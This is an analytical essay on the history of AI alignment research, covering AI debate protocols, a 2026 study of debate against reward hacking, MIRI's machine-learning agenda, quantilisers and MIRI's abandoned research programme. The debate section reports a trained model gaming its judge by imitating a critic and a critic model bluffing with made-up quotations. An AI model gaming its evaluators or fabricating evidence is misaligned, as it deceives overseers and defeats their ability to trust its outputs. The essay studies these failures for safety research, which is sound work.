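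In 2023 Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras published a theory of doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computing, even against a liar who uses vastly more. The theory assumes that the honest debater can write out its whole argument in steps a person could judge, which excludes the cases that had worried Barnes and Christiano. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explained in 2024 that an AI may reach an answer by a short route of its own, while an argument in steps a person could judge would be far too long to produce. Debaters then have to split the problem up and explore only part of it, which brings back obfuscated arguments.

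The same three researchers tackled it directly in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. By then Irving was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had taken up debate as part of its alignment research. In the new protocol, one AI (the prover) splits its claim into smaller ones, and the other (the estimator) gives each a probability. The prover then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that smaller claim.

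The estimator no longer has to find the flaw in the dishonest 1,000-step argument. It can give every step a 99.9% probability of being true. A prover who doesn't know which step is false gains nothing on average by disputing these estimates, because they are as accurate as anyone could make them.

An estimator can also do the same to an honest prover. Suppose that all 1,000 steps are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% probability and treats them as independent, the chance that all are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A judge could hardly tell that 99.9% should have been 100%. The proof therefore assumes that the honest argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps hardly affect the conclusion.

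This narrows the problem, because where the assumptions hold, an honest debater can win without much more computation than a dishonest one. But some true answers may have no stable argument, and the protocol can't reliably confirm those. Stability is close to the robustness that Barnes and Christiano allowed as an exception in 2020. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments robust enough or small enough to check, though nobody has measured how many can.

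In the first practical test, described in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They reported that the incentives went wrong, although they had taken care to match the rewards to the theory.

### The experiments of 2026

The most encouraging result so far comes from Google DeepMind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether debate prevents reward hacking, where a model earns high scores by fooling the judge. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In ordinary training, the model (Alice) wrote a solution and the judge scored it. In debate training, a second copy (Bob) criticised the solution before the judge scored it, and Bob's reward rose as Alice's fell.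 The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice learned to cheat by adding remarks to its solutions that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions included such remarks by the time training was 30% complete. Accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while the rewards kept rising. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without Bob. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but it matters more that accuracy didn't fall afterwards, because developers who lack correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

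Debate needed changes to its setup to achieve this result. In early trials, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit Bob to 150 words, which may also have prevented it from explaining subtle errors. When they weakened the judge, Bob often bluffed and made up quotations. A rebuttal from Alice then helped, although Alice too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

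In 2020, OpenAI's honest critics knew that an argument was wrong but could not persuade the judge. DeepMind's critic failed in almost the opposite way, persuading the judge too easily, even when the solution was right.

The study hardly tests obfuscated arguments. The judge model could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, so it depended on the debaters much less than a person supervising a far more capable system would. The debates also had two or three turns and did not break an argument down into smaller claims. Irving told 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that current models can manage only a couple of turns of such reasoning before their accuracy decays. They can't yet conduct the long debates in which obfuscated arguments would matter most.

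The purpose of debate has also become more modest. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only Alice's first answer and don't mind if Bob lies, as long as the training improves Alice's answers. OpenAI's team had wanted a way to learn anything a model knew. Debate could become a useful training method without achieving that.

Other results are mixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) found that debate worked better than having a single AI argue its case, but only if the judge was capable enough. Kenton and colleagues cite a study by Wells and colleagues in which debate made solutions more accurate, but critics increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections.

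Researchers also disagree about whether the two sides need to improve together, which was central to the original proposal. Gould and colleagues found that a critic helped, but that optimising the critic along with the solver added little. In DeepMind's early trials, however, debating a fixed critic was no better than having no critic. The methods differed, since Gould and colleagues selected the best of many attempts and did not retrain the models. If a fixed critic is enough, the benefits of debate may come more from ordinary criticism than from the contest between equals that was supposed to make the honest side win.

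### How much weight to give the revival

Irving has worked on debate at OpenAI, DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and, from 2026, Resolution, a research organisation he co-founded. His persistence is good evidence that someone who knew about the flaw did not consider it fatal, but weak evidence that he was right. He knew of the theoretical problem before the natural-language experiments made it vivid, and people tend to keep believing in their own inventions.

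Work by other people is more informative, though few of them are complete outsiders. Anthropic had a debate agenda, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, co-wrote the original proposal. Irving is not an author of DeepMind's 2026 paper, but he used to work at DeepMind, and Brown-Cohen co-wrote both that paper and the earlier theory. The researchers with the fewest ties to OpenAI's project, such as Elasky and colleagues, have found that debate helps under some conditions.

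More than a year after he helped publish the prover-estimator protocol, Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. This view carries more weight than his persistence because it goes against his interest. Resolution plans to study six areas, only one of which is the kind of supervision that debate belongs to, and it will count proof that a method fails as a success.

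## MIRI's agenda for machine-learning systems, 2016 to 2017

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, had earlier supplied many of the ideas for an agenda at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a research non-profit in Berkeley whose mission is to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact, according to *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017). MIRI's main programme, agent foundations, was mathematical. One of its problems was how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved.

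In 2016 MIRI added a second programme, on systems that resemble present-day machine learning. It cut back the work in 2017 and said little about why. Jessica Taylor, who led the programme, wrote a much franker explanation that included both evidence about the agenda and facts about herself. Developers use an altered form of one of the agenda's ideas to train language models.

### The eight problems

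MIRI (2016) announced the programme in May. It asked what would follow if techniques like those already in use led to artificial general intelligence. Half the team, namely Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would spend most of their time on this for at least a year. In July, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described eight problems:

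1. Inductive ambiguity identification: getting a classifier to notice when its training examples don't settle a case. If it has seen tanks only on cloudy days, it should ask about a tank in sunshine.
2. Robust human imitation: building systems that can imitate people doing complicated tasks.
3. Informed oversight: getting a system to help the person who judges it, for instance by listing the works its story copied from.
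4. Generalisable environmental goals: making a system want a sandwich in the room, and not just a camera image of one.
5. Conservative concepts: getting a system to make ordinary burritos, and not tiny ones that technically count.
6. Impact measures: penalising side effects, such as demolishing nearby houses for building materials.
7. Mild optimisation: getting a system to stop once it has achieved its goal pretty well.
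8. Averting instrumental incentives: removing a system's default motives to resist shutdown, deceive its operators or compete for resources.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) grouped the first three as ways to increase safety by reducing autonomy. Solutions also had to work for systems far more capable than any that existed.

The attempt at the fourth problem gives a sense of the work. Suppose that a system has learned a model of the world, and that in one state of it, G, there is certainly a sandwich in the room. The system can then score any other state S by how close it is to G:

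U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

Here φ reduces a state to a few numbers, and choosing φ is the hard part. If φ keeps whatever helps to predict future observations, a printed picture of a sandwich scores badly, because moving the camera would expose it. But the system could also connect its sensors to a simulation in which the sandwich looks right from every angle. Taylor and colleagues suggested that φ should also change only slowly. Just before entering the simulation, the system could still have looked around and found no sandwich, so φ would be far from φ(G) and could not jump close to it in one step. They said the approach needed more work. One problem is that a system might enter the simulation gradually, and another is that nobody had stated precisely what the system must not do.

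### Taylor's explanation

Taylor (2017), in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, stressed that she was not speaking for MIRI or her colleagues. AAMLS is short for *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the title of the 2016 paper. She wrote that progress had been slow. She and Ryan Carey, whom MIRI had hired to assist her, had some concrete ideas about ambiguity identification. In retrospect these seemed to be a dead end, though she was not highly confident of that. She and her colleagues understood many of the other problems slightly better but were no closer to solving them.

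She thought the main reason was that the problems were very hard. She had picked them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but she had no strong sense that anyone could solve them. Typically, she knew of a flawed method and had a vague intuition that something better was possible, perhaps because people do better. Researchers in agent foundations had started with stronger intuitions. Before MIRI found logical induction, its method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, they could already suspect that some method would work given unlimited time.

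Not all of this evidence counts against the agenda. Taylor also described it as "going for the throat", because it tried to solve the whole alignment problem, including how to specify goals, for systems with powerful machine learning. If that is right, and the difficulty was less visible in other agendas, then slow progress partly reflects how hard alignment is, and a group that switched to an easier problem would still have to face the hard parts eventually.

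Her preference for theory over experiments is harder to classify. She wrote that the problems did not suit pure theory because there was no clear mathematical standard for a solution. That is a fact about the problems, but how much it mattered depended on the researcher, and someone who liked experiments might have got further. For mild optimisation, for example, the 2016 paper proposed building games with exploitable bugs, similar to old Atari games, and testing which methods could score well without using the bugs. A researcher could run that test without first defining mild optimisation.

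The reason that says least about the agenda is that Taylor kept finding other things she felt better working on. She was "officially lead", but mostly did other things, which she thought had made the official story "somewhat misleading". The activities she listed were:

- logical induction, around September 2016
- why Christiano and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed, in November and December
- a problem with systems that learn by induction, in January and February 2017
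- social epistemology and strategy, from February to April 2017.

(Her list gives 2016 for the last two, evidently by mistake.) Together they cover at least part of seven of the nine months after the paper came out. She thought this was mostly the right choice, because she expected the other work to achieve more.

This makes the slow progress much weaker evidence against the agenda. A few people had given eight hard problems part of their attention for less than a year. I think the result is moderate evidence against one approach to ambiguity identification and very little evidence about the other seven problems. But Taylor's preferences and the difficulty of the problems are not fully separate causes. She suggested that she may have drifted to other work because the problems were so hard, and a promising first result might have kept her interested.

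She had also come to think that several central problems were philosophically hard, so formalising current ideas would fail because the ideas were confused. She thought every agenda she knew of, including agent foundations and Christiano's, either contained "impossible" problems or ignored large parts of the subject. This is a reason to be less attached to any agenda, but it doesn't explain why MIRI dropped this one and kept agent foundations.

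Taylor had also considered it a significant advantage that people outside alignment could understand the agenda, but she had come to think that this encouraged worse research, because outsiders are worse at telling good work from bad. MIRI had wanted the agenda partly to draw machine-learning researchers into alignment. In the same summer, researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which covered some of the same ground, and MIRI cut back its own general outreach as a result. Drawing in researchers had therefore become a less pressing reason to pursue the agenda, whether or not anyone could solve its problems.

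Taylor still recommended the paper to newcomers and was still thinking about how to use machine-learning systems safely, but she no longer used the list of problems to guide her own work.

### MIRI's account

In August 2016 MIRI (2016) said that the agenda would take up about half of its research effort. Its director, Nate Soares, expected modest progress by the end of the year in both of the agenda's areas, error tolerance (keeping a system safe even if its objective is wrong) and value specification (getting the objective right). MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) reported limited progress on error tolerance and weak-to-modest progress on value specification, explaining that the work was very preliminary and that the researchers had spent a lot of time writing up results and proposals. It also said that MIRI had "made more headway" on the agenda. The review gave readers in March 2017 little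 indication that the agenda's leader was mostly working on other things.

*2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018) said that MIRI's announced move towards machine learning seemed to have been smaller in practice than its author had thought, as most of MIRI's work still appeared to be on agent foundations. The author was outside MIRI and judged this from its publications alone.

The forecasts give some support to Taylor's main reason. MIRI had also fallen short of its forecast for error tolerance in 2015, before the agenda existed, when it expected modest progress and made only limited progress. Its work on logical uncertainty, which deals with unproved statements, beat its forecast in 2015 and met it in 2016. The problems in the new agenda may have been harder, or MIRI's researchers may have been better at problems like logical uncertainty.

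The timing is odd if MIRI decided purely on importance. In April, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that its senior staff now thought general AI was likely to arrive sooner, and gave more weight to scenarios where it resembled present-day machine learning. This should have made the agenda more attractive. Yet on 21 March, Soares had forecast only limited progress in both of the agenda's areas for the rest of 2017. His forecast partly reflected how many hours MIRI planned to spend on them.

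MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) said that research priorities had shifted somewhat, "reflecting" the arrival of four researchers and the departure of Taylor and LaVictoire. Work on the agenda had begun to decline before then, since Taylor had been working mainly on other things and the March forecast was already low. Soares may have known in March that people were likely to leave, but their departure can't explain the decline the previous autumn. It helps explain why nobody revived the work.

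Lack of money is not a plausible cause. MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than 2.5 times as much as in 2016. The funder Open Philanthropy had criticised agent foundations in 2016, so wanting to please it would, if anything, have been a reason to keep the machine-learning agenda. Open Philanthropy still more than doubled its support for MIRI in 2017.

MIRI gave its official reason in November 2018. *2017 in review* (2018) said the problems were still highly important, but the work had been "less obviously tractable" than MIRI's other agendas. The section on spending mentioned that the agenda's researchers had moved on to other projects, on good terms. Judging by the other evidence, both statements are true. But the review presents the one about tractability as a research finding, and the one about staff as an explanation of why MIRI had spent less than planned.

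### How MIRI chose its priorities

The agenda may also have fitted poorly with how MIRI decided what was worth doing. MIRI's December 2017 fundraising post described a method it called backchaining, which meant starting from a good outcome, asking what was most likely to bring it about, and repeating the question until it reached something people could do today. MIRI worked back from a good long-term future to a period of stability, then to a limited AI system that could help end the immediate danger, and finally to steering AI developers towards designs that people could understand and align. It did not expect that most other designs could be aligned later without delays of several years.

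*MIRI update and fundraising case* had similarly described MIRI as relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new paradigms more principled than present-day machine learning. An agenda based on present-day methods was therefore a hedge in case MIRI's main view was wrong, which made it easy to cut if it produced little.

Taylor and Soares returned to the subject of planning years later. Soares wrote that the point of having a concrete plan is not to believe it will work, and that he had never been very confident in a plan Taylor had attributed to him. Taylor replied that she had only meant it as an example of a back-chaining plan. They seem to have agreed that such plans were a tool for finding useful work. But the method tends to favour problems that would matter a great deal if solved. Taylor concluded from the agenda that importance and plausibility were not enough for choosing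 a problem, and that a strong intuition that it is solvable is a better guide. She admitted that such intuitions can be wrong, but thought that pursuing the research would test them.

### How the agenda disappeared from the records

By December 2017 MIRI had divided its research into new categories and placed most of the agenda under "robust delegation", the study of how to hand a task safely to another agent. Its progress reports no longer had headings for error tolerance and value specification, the two areas with disappointing scores.

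The *2017 in review* gave robust delegation 3 out of 5 for progress in 2015 and 4 out of 5 for 2016. MIRI had previously given the same scores to a different area, Vingean reflection, which concerns how a reasoner can trust itself and its successors. Error tolerance had earlier scored 1 in both years, and value specification had scored 1 and then 2. MIRI said openly that it had adapted old forecasts to the new terms, and there is no reason to suspect it of hiding anything. Still, someone who read only the new report would think that robust delegation, which contained most of Taylor's agenda, had been doing well all along.

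Some work under the new heading continued the old themes, including a classification of the ways optimising a measure can ruin it. So MIRI absorbed part of the agenda into its other research without announcing that it had dropped anything.

### Mild optimisation and the quantiliser

The idea that spread most widely came from the seventh problem, how to stop a system from trying too hard. Taylor and colleagues described a flaw in the obvious solution of telling the system to settle for a result that is good enough. If the target is at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success, the first plan the system considers may be to make as many as physically possible. That plan could meet the target, and nothing in the instruction would make the system look for a less extreme one.

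Taylor had already proposed the quantiliser as an alternative, in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. The paper addressed cases such as a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. The quantiliser discards all but the highest-ranked fraction *q* of a trusted distribution *p* and picks at random from what remains.

To make the remaining probabilities add up to 1, the quantiliser has to divide them by *q*. Its own distribution, *Q*, therefore satisfies *Q*(*x*) ≤ *p*(*x*)/*q* for every action *x*. If *c*(*x*) is the hidden cost of an action, and is never negative, then

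E_Q[*c*] = Σ *Q*(*x*)*c*(*x*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*) = E_p[*c*]/*q*

A quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. If a random trusted action causes a disaster one time in a million, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 times. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the disaster is or which actions cause it, but it requires that costs are never negative. Otherwise, hidden benefits could cancel hidden harms in the trusted average, and the quantiliser might pick only the harmful actions.

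Taylor and colleagues called the lack of a suitable trusted distribution the main problem. A random action from such a distribution has to be safe, and a random action from its top 1% has to be good enough to do the job. If only one action in a million would do the job, *q* has to be about one in a million, and the bound then allows the expected cost to rise a millionfold.

### The drift penalty in language models

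A pretrained language model offers a candidate for *p*. It assigns a probability to every possible answer, and most of its answers resemble things people write. The penalised objective that developers use is then E[*r*] − β · KL(π ‖ *p*), and the distribution that maximises it is

π*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. One can check this by rewriting the objective as β log *Z* − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*.

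Like the quantiliser, this method moves probability from ordinary actions to high-reward ones. But a quantiliser uses only the ranking of actions by reward, so how far the best action is ahead of the others doesn't matter. With the penalty, an action's weight grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions. One is harmful and has the highest reward, and the rest share a lower reward. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 chooses among 100 actions, so it picks the harmful one 1% of the time. With β = 1 and a reward advantage of 7, the penalised system gives the harmful action a weight of *e*⁷, or about 1,097, against a total of 999 for the others, so it picks the harmful action about 52% of the time.

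| Reward advantage of the harmful action | Quantiliser, *q* = 0.1 | Penalty, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 7 | 1% | 52% |
| 10 | 1% | 96% |

The penalty is safer than the quantiliser for small advantages. It fails when the reward is badly wrong about a rare action, which is the case the quantiliser was meant for. A larger β helps. At β = 2, an advantage of 7 produces the harmful action only about 3% of the time. But choosing β well requires knowing roughly how large the reward's errors can be.

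The two systems drift about equally far from the trusted distribution on average. The quantiliser's KL divergence from it is ln 10, or about 2.3. With an advantage of about 6.6, the penalised system has the same divergence and picks the harmful action 43% of the time, since a system can put all the divergence it is allowed into a single bad action.

If the reward has a fixed range, the penalty limits any one action's probability to at most exp(range/β) times its original value. With a range of 7 and β = 1, that is about 1,097 times. This guarantee depends on the reward's scale and is very weak unless β is large. The penalty does not provide the quantiliser's limit of 1/*q*, which holds however wrong the reward is.

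A simpler technique, sampling *n* answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest reward, comes much closer to the original. No answer can become more than *n* times as likely as before, because it has to appear among the *n* samples. With ten samples, the harmful action in the example comes up about 1% of the time, as it does with the quantiliser. The bound applies only if the developer leaves the model unchanged. Repeatedly training it on the selected answers would let the increases multiply.

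### Whether the field got there by accident

The forum participant who compared the penalty to quantilisers thought that the field had adopted it by accident. There may have been some influence, since Taylor and colleagues credited Christiano, and to a lesser extent Dario Amodei, with some of the agenda's initial ideas, and both later worked at OpenAI. But that doesn't show that either of them drew on quantilisers there. It seems more likely that both methods came from an existing practice in machine learning, which was to penalise extreme solutions to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2016 that this practice was relevant to mild optimisation, but as far as they knew, nobody had yet penalised a system for optimising too hard.

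The connection is also closer than "accident" suggests. A reward model learns from people's judgements of fairly normal text, so its scores mean little for very strange text. A language model optimised hard enough for a high score can produce text that the reward model rates highly but people find worthless. Developers had not set out to solve Taylor's problem, but models trained without the penalty produced such text, which is a small and harmless case of the failure she wanted to prevent. In that failure, a system optimises an imperfect objective beyond the point where it makes sense.

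If developers did find the remedy independently, that is stronger evidence for the research direction than if they had borrowed it, because it shows that the problem arises in practice and that staying near a trusted distribution helps. It also suggests that Taylor's difficulty with the agenda was partly one of method, since she lacked a mathematical standard for a solution, while developers could simply read the output. However, a rare harmful action is harder to notice than unreadable text. Developers who adjust the penalty until the text reads well have no particular reason to make it strong enough for the case the quantiliser was designed to handle.

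## MIRI's undisclosed research programme, 2017 to 2020

MIRI was already starting another research programme when it cut back its machine-learning agenda in 2017. The new programme became its largest project, and in December 2020 its leaders announced that it had "largely failed". The announcement was unusually blunt for a research group, but MIRI had kept most of the results private, so outsiders could not tell whether the idea was bad or MIRI had carried it out badly.

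### What MIRI made public

MIRI had wanted since 2015 to pursue several lines of research at once when it could support a larger team, and it said in *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* that it was starting to do so. It published the fullest description of this research in November 2018, in its *2018 Update*, which several staff members wrote and Soares signed. The most ambitious aim was to find new foundations for optimisation that would not rest on gradient descent.

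Developers train nearly all modern AI by gradient descent. A program measures how wrong a neural network's answers are, changes each of its numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody designs what happens inside the network, so it may end up pursuing something other than what its developers trained it for. MIRI compared this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control. The alternative MIRI wanted would have to be about as widely applicable as gradient descent and much easier to understand and direct. It did not have to be as fast, and MIRI did not expect it to perform tasks such as sorting cat pictures any time soon.

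MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and to experiment on deeper alignment problems than people had previously put into software. One question was whether the amount of optimisation inside an optimiser could be limited without leaving loopholes. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a forerunner of the work about three years earlier.

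The programme's purpose was what MIRI called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, a child who wonders what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity" needs better concepts before any answer will help. MIRI thought that everyone, including its own staff, was still similarly confused about ideas such as "optimisation". It acknowledged that for the moment people would have to recognise progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from working examples.

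In the same update, MIRI announced that it would keep most results private unless it specifically decided to release them. One reason was that a better understanding of optimisation might help people build dangerous systems sooner. Some discoveries carry no such risk. Interval arithmetic, for example, makes errors in a calculation visible by giving upper and lower limits for each result, but it doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory, by contrast, gave rise to machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own discoveries would resemble. It also reported that researchers thought more freely in closed meetings, and that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took a lot of time.

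MIRI expected the policy to speed up its research overall, but it listed substantial drawbacks. Recruiting would be harder, outside scientists would have less chance to criticize its work, and donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In its December 2019 fundraiser, MIRI (2019) told donors that it had doubled its research team in two years. The team would reach 20 in February, and MIRI expected to add about ten more by the end of 2021. Soares wrote that progress had been slower than expected but that he had a sense of "steady progress", because he felt less confused each week than the week before. For example, he had noticed that order theory, the mathematics of how things can be ranked, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He expected exciting results on the main obstacles to alignment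 "reasonably soon".

A year later MIRI (2020) announced that its senior staff had become more pessimistic. Soares wrote that the project had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing their main efforts on it. Some researchers were leaving MIRI, some were trying to rescue the work, and others were exploring different ideas.

The two accounts are closer than the quoted phrases suggest. Soares had already written in 2019 that he was disappointed and had expected exciting results sooner. The 2019 post was also an appeal for $1 million, which gave MIRI a reason to dwell on the good news, while the 2020 post contained no specific appeal. Still, Soares had forecast results, and after a year without them he was no longer willing to wait. A year is not very long for this kind of research, and he had noted in 2019 that years can pass between sizeable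 results.

By "failed", he meant that two people had lost most of their hope in the research, not that it had failed a test it could have passed. A member of MIRI's staff later explained that the organisation would put everything it had into an idea that offered a significant amount of hope, and would help to fund one that offered even a tiny scrap. By late 2020 the programme no longer met the first standard, though it might still have met the second. MIRI went on supporting the work on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, after its leaders had dropped it.

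### Three possible causes

Soares was unsure whether the project failed because of "implementation failures on our part", the inherent difficulty of the domain, or flaws in the theory. These explanations would have quite different implications for someone else with the same idea.

- If MIRI carried out the work badly, the idea is still more or less untested. A team with better management or different skills might succeed, but it would want to know what MIRI's mistakes were so as not to repeat them.
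- If the domain is too hard, a better team with the same theory would probably get stuck too, and so might a team with a different theory. The goal could still suit someone with much more time or many more people.
- If the theory is wrong, nobody should try it again. But a different theory of how to replace gradient descent might work, and the failure would say little about its chances.

Suppose, for illustration, that the three causes are equally likely, and that a capable new team would have a 30% chance of success if the problem was MIRI's execution, 5% if it was the domain, and none if it was the theory. Someone who doesn't know the cause should then estimate the chance of success at about 12%. A team that required at least 15% would not start, and one time in three it would be giving up a 30% chance. A team that required only 10% would start, and two times in three its chance would be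 5% or zero.

Many of MIRI's staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory and thought someone might rescue the projects by finding and correcting mistakes in MIRI's approach. This suggests that they thought the approach was more likely to be at fault than the theory. But Soares, like Irving with debate, was judging an idea he had helped to invent. The two causes can also be hard to separate, because competent people working on a problem that is too hard for them can look disorganised.

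Soares gave one more reason, which is even less informative about the idea. He and Yudkowsky lost hope partly because the work was too slow, given how soon they thought artificial general intelligence might arrive. MIRI had already written in 2018 that haste was essential, but it had not stated publicly how slow would be too slow. The argument only applies to people who share MIRI's view of the deadline.

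### Money, departures and the pandemic

MIRI was not short of money in 2020. It received about $6.4 million that year: $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on long-term risks, and about $1.1 million from other contributors. This was roughly $1 million less than MIRI then expected to spend in 2020, but it had reserves. In April MIRI (2020) announced its largest grant ever, $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy. Together with the rest of an earlier grant, this provided $4.38 million a year, or between 58% and 73% of what MIRI expected to spend in 2021.

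MIRI held no fundraiser that winter, because it wanted to wait until its plans were firmer. In a summary of the announcement, MIRI (2020) called its funding situation "good". It didn't hold another fundraiser until 2025, and MIRI (2025) credited this to the support it had received in 2020 and 2021.

Pressure from the main funder, Open Philanthropy, is also an unlikely cause. The grant was for general support, so MIRI could spend it on whatever research it liked. Open Philanthropy said that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, and that it saw the pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had before.

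The decision seems to have caused the staff departures. MIRI said some people were leaving because it was moving away from work they were particularly suited for. Its later figures fit this explanation, with the team at its largest in 2020 and spending at its lowest in 2022, after MIRI had scaled back. Soares and Yudkowsky, the two most obvious champions of the programme, stayed. However, Soares spoke only for himself and Yudkowsky, so it is unclear whether Fallenstein, the third source of the ideas, was still involved or agreed.

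The pandemic probably affected the timing. In March 2020 MIRI moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas, where many of the researchers lived and worked together. MIRI described the effect of the upheaval as mostly good, reporting shorter feedback cycles, experiments aimed more directly at the questions that mattered, and, as a result, more changes of direction. The biggest of these was giving up the 2017 programme. If the upheaval nevertheless slowed the researchers down, 2020 was not a fair test of the forecast that Soares had made in December.

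The move may therefore have brought the decision forward, but the disappointment with progress had begun by 2019. MIRI's other research continued through the same upheaval. In 2020, for example, Scott Garrabrant published a new mathematical framework for describing agents, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published one for reasoners that may not be able to imagine the true state of the world. A move to another city was still under discussion in May 2021, when Bensinger (2021) asked readers for advice in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*, so MIRI did not end the programme to clear the way for it.

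MIRI also had no more attractive project to move to. Its leaders were still searching for plans and remained pessimistic about most of what other groups were doing. This is one of the better reasons to believe that they really had lost hope in the research, since people are more tempted to call old work disappointing when they have something better to replace it.

### How a later MIRI team worked

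Nobody who worked on the programme seems to have published a detailed account of what went wrong. The closest substitute is *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), in which several researchers describe their experience on a different project. Soares mentored their small, mostly junior team from September 2022 as they tried to understand idealised forms of goal-directed thinking.

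Thomas Kwa, one of the team, was underwhelmed by the results and blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's eccentric methods and difficulty communicating with him. Soares talked to the team for about four hours a day in one week out of six, so feedback was slow. He also kept most of his detailed ideas from them, because he thought those ideas were close to insights that could make AI more powerful. Kwa found that the secrecy rules discouraged the team from sharing even its own ideas, since members would first have had to work out how much of each idea came from Soares.

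When the team eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had worked at MIRI, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier had he heard them sooner. MIRI had predicted in 2018 that secrecy would deprive it of this sort of outside feedback.

Other members disagreed with Kwa about how bad things were. Jeremy Gillen agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment and thought communication problems had roughly halved its speed. But he had learned more in six months than at any other time, and he thought the secrecy was basically reasonable. Vivek Hebbar was still excited about a direction that had come out of the mentoring.

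This makes it more plausible that poor execution contributed to the earlier failure, because both projects involved Soares and the same culture of secrecy. Bird Concept and Kwa had also heard former MIRI employees complain about having to build things without knowing what they were for, which may refer to the 2017 programme. But the team's experience is also evidence that the domain is hard. Kwa described abandoning one direction after another as each proved intractable or irrelevant, and thought that people needed far more experience to have a hope of succeeding. The two projects are only loosely comparable, since the earlier one had several experienced engineers and its inventors worked on it themselves.

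### The change of strategy in 2024

At the start of 2024, Malo Bourgon, who had written the 2020 announcement and was now chief executive, set out a new strategy. MIRI had shifted during 2023 towards seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Policy and communications would probably take priority over research, although some research would continue.

Bourgon gave two main reasons. First, MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because recent language models had been more impressive than some of its staff expected. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Second, MIRI had found politicians and the public more willing to listen than it had expected. A magazine article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium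 on large training runs had drawn many readers, and Bourgon had taken part in a US Senate forum on AI.

MIRI cited the deadline in both announcements. In 2020 it thought that one programme was too slow to meet it, and planned to look for a better one. By 2024 it thought that the whole field was too slow, and Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that people should find ways to make themselves smarter before attempting technical alignment. Only the later announcement included an attractive alternative.

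The failed programme probably contributed to MIRI's change of strategy, because its end left the organisation's two most influential researchers without a direction they believed in. But the 2024 strategy adds almost no evidence about the programme itself, because MIRI would drop even a good technical agenda if it believed that none could succeed in time.

One MIRI staff member added a dissenting note to the strategy, arguing that MIRI was better at research in the longer run. MIRI also parted with its agent foundations team in 2024. A reader commenting on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter had first thought this a serious mistake, but decided after talking to the team that they would be better off outside an organisation "not hopeful about their work".

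### Sincere but impossible to check

Soares's admission is probably sincere, because he had something to lose by making it. In 2018 he had put his name to the statement that "none of us expect this research to die soon". He and Yudkowsky had helped to invent the ideas, and MIRI had hired people and raised money to pursue them. He could easily have described the work as progressing slowly for another year, especially since nobody outside MIRI could have contradicted him. He had less to lose than it seems, though, because MIRI already had most of its money for 2021 and its supporters tend to admire people who admit mistakes.

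Later accounts are consistent with the announcement, but they all come from people at MIRI, so their agreement adds little support. In a discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee said, as a personal opinion, that the "research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee was probably referring to this programme, despite the different dates.

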